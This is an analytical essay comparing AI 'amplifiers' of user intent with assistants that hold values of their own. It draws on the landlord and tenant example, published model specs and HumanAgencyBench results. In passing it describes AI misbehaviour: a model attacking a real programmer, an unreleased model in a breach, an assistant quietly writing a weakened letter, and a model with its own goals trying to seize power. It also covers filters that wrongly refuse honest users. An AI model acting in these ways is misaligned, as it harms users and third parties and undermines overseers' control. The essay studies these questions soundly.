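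Agents that work for days without direction make the counterfactual unclear. If a user starts an agent on Friday and reads the results on Monday, the alternative might be that she worked all weekend, hired someone or did nothing. Each alternative gives a different uplift, and the agent will have made thousands of choices that she never considered. It can also make far more attempts than she could, and a trial that compared single attempts would miss this uplift. If an attack works once in 1,000 tries, one attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, while 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

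For such agents, developers have to assess directly what the system might do. If a model has a dangerous capability and can carry out a long attack without human direction, OpenAI's framework calls for a report on safeguards against the model itself. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Neither assessment requires an estimate of what a user would have achieved alone, so both are better suited to cases like the Hugging Face breach, in which the model was unreleased and no customer had asked for anything.

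## When the user's intent is harmful, unclear or in conflict with others

Suppose the tenant's letter about her boiler reaches a landlord who would rather find a new tenant than repair it. He tells an AI system that can read and send his email, "Get my tenant out by Friday." He has no lawful way to do that. If he had time to do it himself, he would probably forge a council notice saying the building is unsafe.

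An accurate amplifier will forge the notice for him, and will cite the correct regulation in it if his extra resources include a guide to housing law. Biddulph expects that an amplifier won't scheme, because a user would never scheme against himself, but this user is scheming against someone else.

### One request, three designs

The table gives made-up probabilities for what the landlord would do and what four systems would write. Two of the systems are versions of the same design, an amplifier with a fixed rule against forgery.

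| | Forged notice | Bluff in his own name | Lawful letter | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord, and a pure amplifier | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Amplifier that refuses whenever it predicts a forgery | 0% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Amplifier that predicts again until it avoids a forgery | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Assistant with values of its own | 0% | 5% | 65% | 30% |

With the pure amplifier, the tenant bears the risk, although she never chose to use the system and may not know it exists.

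The rule stops the forgeries, but its effect on the tenant depends on what the system does instead. If it refuses, the landlord still gets a bluff, such as a false claim that bailiffs are coming on Friday, 30% of the time. If it discards the forgery and predicts again, the other two probabilities grow in proportion, and he gets the bluff 75% of the time. The tenant still bears the risk of any trick that the rule's author didn't foresee.

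Fixed rules also turn away honest users. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a sample council notice, and 100 of them plan to forge one to deceive a tenant. A filter refuses 90% of the dishonest requests and 2% of the honest ones. It stops 90 of the forgers, but more than two thirds of its refusals are mistakes, because it also refuses 198 honest people, such as charity workers who teach tenants to spot fakes.

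An assistant with values of its own can object to the bluff as well as the forgery, because it gives weight to the tenant's interests and doesn't need a rule for every trick. It might offer the landlord a lawful notice and explain how long the process takes. But if the tenant has stopped paying for no good reason, the landlord needs a firm demand for the rent, and an assistant that favours tenants may use the same discretion to write a weak one without telling him. The developer's mistakes about values would also affect every user, since every copy of the model shares them.

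### When the user wants power

The stakes are highest when the user wants illegitimate power. Suppose a president who has lost an election needs 100 officials to falsify the count, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The real chance is probably higher because officials influence one another through fear and loyalty, but needing so many people is still a safeguard.

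If copies of a pure amplifier do the officials' work, none of them refuses, and the whole country bears the risk. Fixed refusals help only as long as the president can't get the developer to remove them. An assistant with values of its own might refuse even if the developer wanted it to comply, but its copies would tend to decide alike. If the model has a 95% chance of refusing and all its copies make the same choice, the plan has a 5% chance of going ahead. That is more than eight times the chance with 100 officials deciding independently, even though each official was very likely to obey.

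Predicting what the president would want after careful reflection may not help. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill of Forethought said that any single ruler probably has mistaken moral views and would keep them even after reflecting. He also thinks people with total power are less likely to reflect well, because much good reflection comes from dealing with others. Wiblin added that the process of rising to supreme power probably selects for some bad traits.

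### From a hammer to an AI with its own goals

MacAskill describes a range of possible AI characters. At one end is a wholly obedient AI, which he compares to a hammer. Its owner can use it to hit a nail or someone's head, and it is "just an extension of my will". At the other end is an AI with entirely its own goals, which might help people if they paid it or if it felt like it. He says the range probably has several dimensions, and the interesting debate is about where between the extremes we want AI to be.

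A pure amplifier is close to the hammer. The best argument for staying near that end is that a person still makes every decision. We know whom to blame for the landlord's forgery, and no company has added its own aims to his letters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) takes a related view, treating benefit to humanity as the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. A model that pursued this goal autonomously might override a user whenever it judged that doing so would benefit humanity.

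Today's chatbots already differ slightly from a tool like a hammer because they refuse some requests. MacAskill's examples are a request for the design of smallpox and a request for help hiding an affair. Hiding an affair is legal, but chatbots may also decline or question that request.

He would go further and give AI systems some prosocial drives, meaning tendencies to help people other than the user. He expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, often without strong views about the result. In those cases, a small nudge from the AI could do a lot of good for others with little downside for the user, and could sometimes lead to a result she would prefer on reflection. Since AI systems may eventually do most of the world's work, small differences in their character could have very large effects.

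Wiblin objected that many people find this creepy. A user who shares the values behind the nudges may not mind them, but if people with very different views had trained the model, she would wonder how it was changing its answers to steer her. MacAskill would keep the drives broad and uncontroversial, well short of promoting a particular moral view. That reduces the problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as uncontroversial, and MacAskill notes that a handful of AI companies currently make such choices.

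Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes draft rules under which a model may raise a consideration the user has missed, but must do so openly and not disguise it as part of what the user asked for. In one example, a senator's aide asks which health bills would pass and be popular with voters. The model recommends bills on those grounds, then separately mentions a pandemic bill that would do neither but could matter enormously. In another, an executive wants to justify giving a safety team very little computing power. The model openly disagrees, then helps him find an honest way to explain the decision.

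Under the rules, the model also considers whether the user would thank it for challenging her question, "either now or in hindsight". The model uses this user counterfactual only to decide whether to speak up. If it guesses wrong, the user is briefly irritated, whereas an amplifier that misjudged what she would want in hindsight might send the wrong letter. The proposal is tentative and took a couple of days' work. It also does little to help the tenant, because the model will help the landlord once it has voiced its disagreement, unless his plan is harmful enough to trigger a separate rule.

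MacAskill doesn't recommend the far end of the range, but developers could end up there by accident if training gave a model goals they hadn't intended. He suggests making AI systems averse to risk and offering them deals, so that a model with its own aims would rather take a modest payment than try to take over. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, it will refuse anything below $500 trillion. If it instead values each tenfold increase in its wealth equally, already has $1 million and would keep that after a failed attempt, it should accept about $32 billion. The deal only works if the model trusts people to pay, and MacAskill admits that the model might suspect a trap.

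### Present wishes and second thoughts

AI companies publish rules that place their models somewhere on this range. OpenAI's current version dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company lists five values: faithfulness to human intent (which it calls the foundation), minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

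This sounds close to an amplifier, but the rules on reflection differ. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret an angry email. GPT may raise that possibility and help her think it over, but it must not treat its forecast of what she would decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI reasons that a model that privately works out what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs.

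Suppose a user tells the system at midnight to send an angry email to her manager, and the system is 95% sure that she would hold back if she slept on it. An amplifier that predicts her as she is tonight sends the email. Biddulph's version, which predicts what she would do if she acted deliberately, does not send it. Under OpenAI's rules, GPT should warn her and then respect her answer. Predicting a careful choice conflicts with respecting her decision only when she has made up her mind and the system predicts that she will change it. There is no conflict in the Thai restaurant example because she hasn't chosen a restaurant.

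OpenAI also protects other people from the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets "red line" principles, which Mowshowitz reports the company left unchanged. They forbid uses such as making biological weapons, persecution and mass surveillance, or eroding participation in civic life. They should therefore rule out the president's plan, whatever he wants. A lie to one tenant isn't on that scale, so her protection depends on the ordinary rules about harm, which take more judgment to apply.

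Users can now override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which they previously could not, and this directly affects bystanders. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but passes on an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. OpenAI has also told GPT to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. This addresses the kind of reasoning Mythos 5 used when it attacked a real programmer. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that OpenAI concedes its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules.

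Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 emphasizes human control. The company intends the 37-page document to guide models from 2027 on (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft bans certain actions, and Microsoft has asked for comments on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct*).

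Control is a separate issue from fidelity. A rule that people can always stop the model would let the user cancel the angry email, but wouldn't determine whether the model should act on what the user wants tonight or what they will want tomorrow. It also wouldn't protect the tenant, because her landlord is in control. She would need one of the bans to cover what he is doing.

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is furthest from treating the model as a hammer. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a user wants now, her deeper goal and her long-term wellbeing, while respecting her right to make decisions about her own life. Anthropic accepts the kinds of dependence that a user would endorse on reflection, so Claude does not need to teach coding to someone who only wants working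 code. Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses what the user would endorse on reflection to shape how the model helps, but does not permit the model to override her present decision because it predicts she would change her mind.

Anthropic's argument about power is much like the one about the 100 officials. People who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to be one of those "many hands", even if the request comes from Anthropic. A few absolute prohibitions reinforce this. Even so, the copies of Claude are identical, so a clever argument that persuaded one might persuade them all.

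### Asking before knowing what you want

All of these rules assume that a user has wishes to follow, even if she might later change them. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026), Jo, De Simone and colleagues argue that people often turn to AI before they have worked out what they want. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room. The paper uses the term "Fantasia interaction" for cases where a system commits to one reading of a request that was only an early sign of what the user wanted.

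The researchers give three reasons why this happens. People prefer quick results to careful planning. They have a poor idea of what help an AI system could give, so they ask it for a draft when they might have asked it for questions. And much of what people want is hard to put into words until they have seen some possibilities or run into an obstacle.

An amplifier has trouble when the user hasn't yet decided what she wants. Suppose an applicant to medical school asks for a personal statement. An amplifier could predict what she would write in a month, but she would still be working out what she wanted to say during that month. In one simulated month, she rereads her old diary and writes about her grandmother's illness. In another, a friend asks about her summer job in a care home, and she writes about that. Both predictions are faithful to her, but she hasn't yet chosen between them. A clarifying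 question won't settle the matter if she doesn't have an answer yet.

**Weakness of will** causes a different problem, in which the user has two clear wishes that conflict, as with the phone locked in the drawer. In economists' standard model of present bias, a person counts today's costs and benefits in full but multiplies everything later by a number β below 1. Suppose a student can work through a problem set, which costs her 3 units of effort tonight and brings 5 units of benefit in next month's exam. She could instead get the answers from a chatbot, which costs nothing and teaches her nothing. If β is 0.5, the value of doing the work is

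- decided tonight: 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5
- decided a week ahead: 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 1

so she plans all week to do the work, then asks for the answers when the evening comes. Both predictions of her are accurate. More information wouldn't reconcile them, because she knows the same facts each time. A system that learns from chat logs will mostly learn the decision she makes in the evening.

High satisfaction ratings can hide harm to users. Jo and colleagues describe a burnt-out worker who asks for productivity tips, gets some good ones and leaves happy but still burnt out. If developers reward replies that please users at the time, they will train models to give more replies like these. Subscriptions make the problem worse because another quick request seems free once a user has paid.

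The system's output can also change what a user wants. A first draft can become the reference point for everything that follows, which the paper calls anchoring. Suppose the applicant is equally ready to write about her grandmother or the care home, but 80% of the time keeps the subject of whichever draft she sees. A model that always writes about the grandmother will seem to predict such applicants' choices with 80% accuracy, although only half would have chosen that subject without seeing the draft. A developer could detect this by choosing at random which draft each applicant sees. If their intentions were settled, the draft would not affect the final subject. Here, the care home is the subject of 80% of final statements after a draft about it, and 20% after a draft about the grandmother.

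Jo and colleagues want models to choose between suggesting other ways of helping, asking for missing information, helping the user form a goal, and simply doing the work. Choosing is the hard part, because a short request is very weak evidence of someone's state of mind. Their case rests mainly on earlier research into how people make decisions and use computers, and their own tests were informal trials of two existing training methods. Given that research, the problem is probably common, but they don't estimate how common it is or how much anchoring affects ordinary users. Measuring this properly requires knowing how a user would have behaved after a different reply, and they don't yet trust simulated users to predict that.

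### How well assistants support their users' agency

In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure some of these failures. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. They had GPT-4.1 write and screen 500 user messages for each of six kinds of behaviour, then sent all 3,000 to 20 assistants. Another model, o3, scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for specific faults.

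| A good reply | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for crucial missing information | 12.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) 66.9%; 12 models below 10% |
| Accepts the user's unusual values | 41.6% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 23.3% |
| Corrects a false statement in the message | 30.7% | Anthropic 34.8%, Google 22.2% |
| Leaves an important life decision to the user | 38.7% | Anthropic 60.7%, OpenAI 21.2% |
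| Guides a student without giving the answer | 30.5% | xAI 48.3%, other developers 27.7% to 33.1% |
| Declines to become a partner or a professional adviser | 37.2% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5% |

The overall average is about 32%. Scores come from deductions, so a reply could be helpful in several ways and still score zero. The average therefore doesn't mean that the assistants supported agency in a third of cases.

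The generally low scores for asking questions fit the argument about unformed goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a high score, but it fell after almost any addition to the user's message, even a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant.

The values test used deliberately odd preferences. For example, a user who cares about palindromic numbers might have to choose between one of those and more money. Claude models scored highest overall and did most to protect users from handing over control of their lives, but they scored lowest on this test because they more often steered users towards the conventional benefit. This is a small, harmless version of what Wiblin worried about.

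People also disagree about what supports a user's agency. In the test about life decisions, the user explicitly asks the model to decide and gives reasons, such as stress, so a model loses points for doing what she asks. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users would reasonably prefer low-scoring behaviour, such as an experienced user who knows her question is ambiguous but wants a quick best guess. The researchers also had 468 people mark 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the agreement between o3, the automatic marker, and the average person was 0.58, while individuals' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The automatic marking was therefore at least as close to the average view as a typical person's, though people agreed only weakly with each other.

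The assistants in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have replaced them. Capability alone didn't reliably raise scores in 2025, so we can't infer from the results whether the newer models do better. On the test about life decisions, OpenAI's models ranged from 2.1% for GPT-4.1 mini to 48.8% for o3.

No amplifier was tested, but an accurate one should do very well on unusual values, since it would choose the palindrome whenever the user would. It should do badly on life decisions, because it is designed to predict what the user would decide. It would correct a false statement only if the user would have caught the error with more time.

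### The case for the amplifier

Someone who favours amplifiers can accept that a pure one is unsafe in the landlord's hands and still want to keep the model's predictions separate from its restrictions. A developer could leave the amplifier without values and have another program check its output. People could read, test and argue about that program's rules, which is much harder when values are spread throughout a network. The amplifier could also help with the checking. The landlord may claim that he needs a sample notice for a training course, but a system that has read his emails will probably infer what he wants it for. This would catch forgers who fool an ordinary filter, but it would require close surveillance of every user, and models don't yet predict individuals well enough to justify many accusations. Checking is also less useful when the amplifier provides little uplift, as when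 the landlord could copy a notice from the internet.

A defender can answer the worry about power by arguing that the danger comes from giving amplifiers to only a few people. OpenAI also argues for wide access over control by a small group. If the tenant has an amplifier too, she can use it to phone the council and find out that the notice is fake. Wide access works well against lies that are easy to check, but badly when attack is easier than defence, as with a biological weapon, or when one side starts out with far more power. Even if a protester has an amplifier too, the president can use his to direct an army.

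Biddulph's idea of simulating many people who negotiate is a different way to handle conflicts between users and others. A model could predict what the landlord and the tenant would agree on if they talked it through. Perhaps the tenant would leave in two months in return for a month's free rent. But the landlord's system has little information about her, so its prediction of what she would accept would be a guess. Someone would also have to decide who else belongs in the negotiation, and what happens if one of the parties would never agree.

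When users don't know what they want, an amplifier can do less of the work for them. The applicant's amplifier could stop early, as Empower does with code, and predict only the notes and two rough openings she would write in her first afternoon, instead of a finished statement. She would then pick an opening or reject both, and the next prediction would start from her actual choice. If she chose on a bad evening, as the student does, a developer could show her what she would have planned a week earlier and let her decide which plan to follow, which OpenAI's rules also allow.

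The best reply is that an assistant has the same problem. When the applicant hasn't settled on a subject, any system that writes the whole statement has to choose one for her. An amplifier bases the choice on what it knows about her, while an assistant may base it on its own character. Post-trained assistants produce less varied text than base models, which suggests that they would also write much the same statement for many applicants. An amplifier would at least write different statements for different people, if it could tell them apart.
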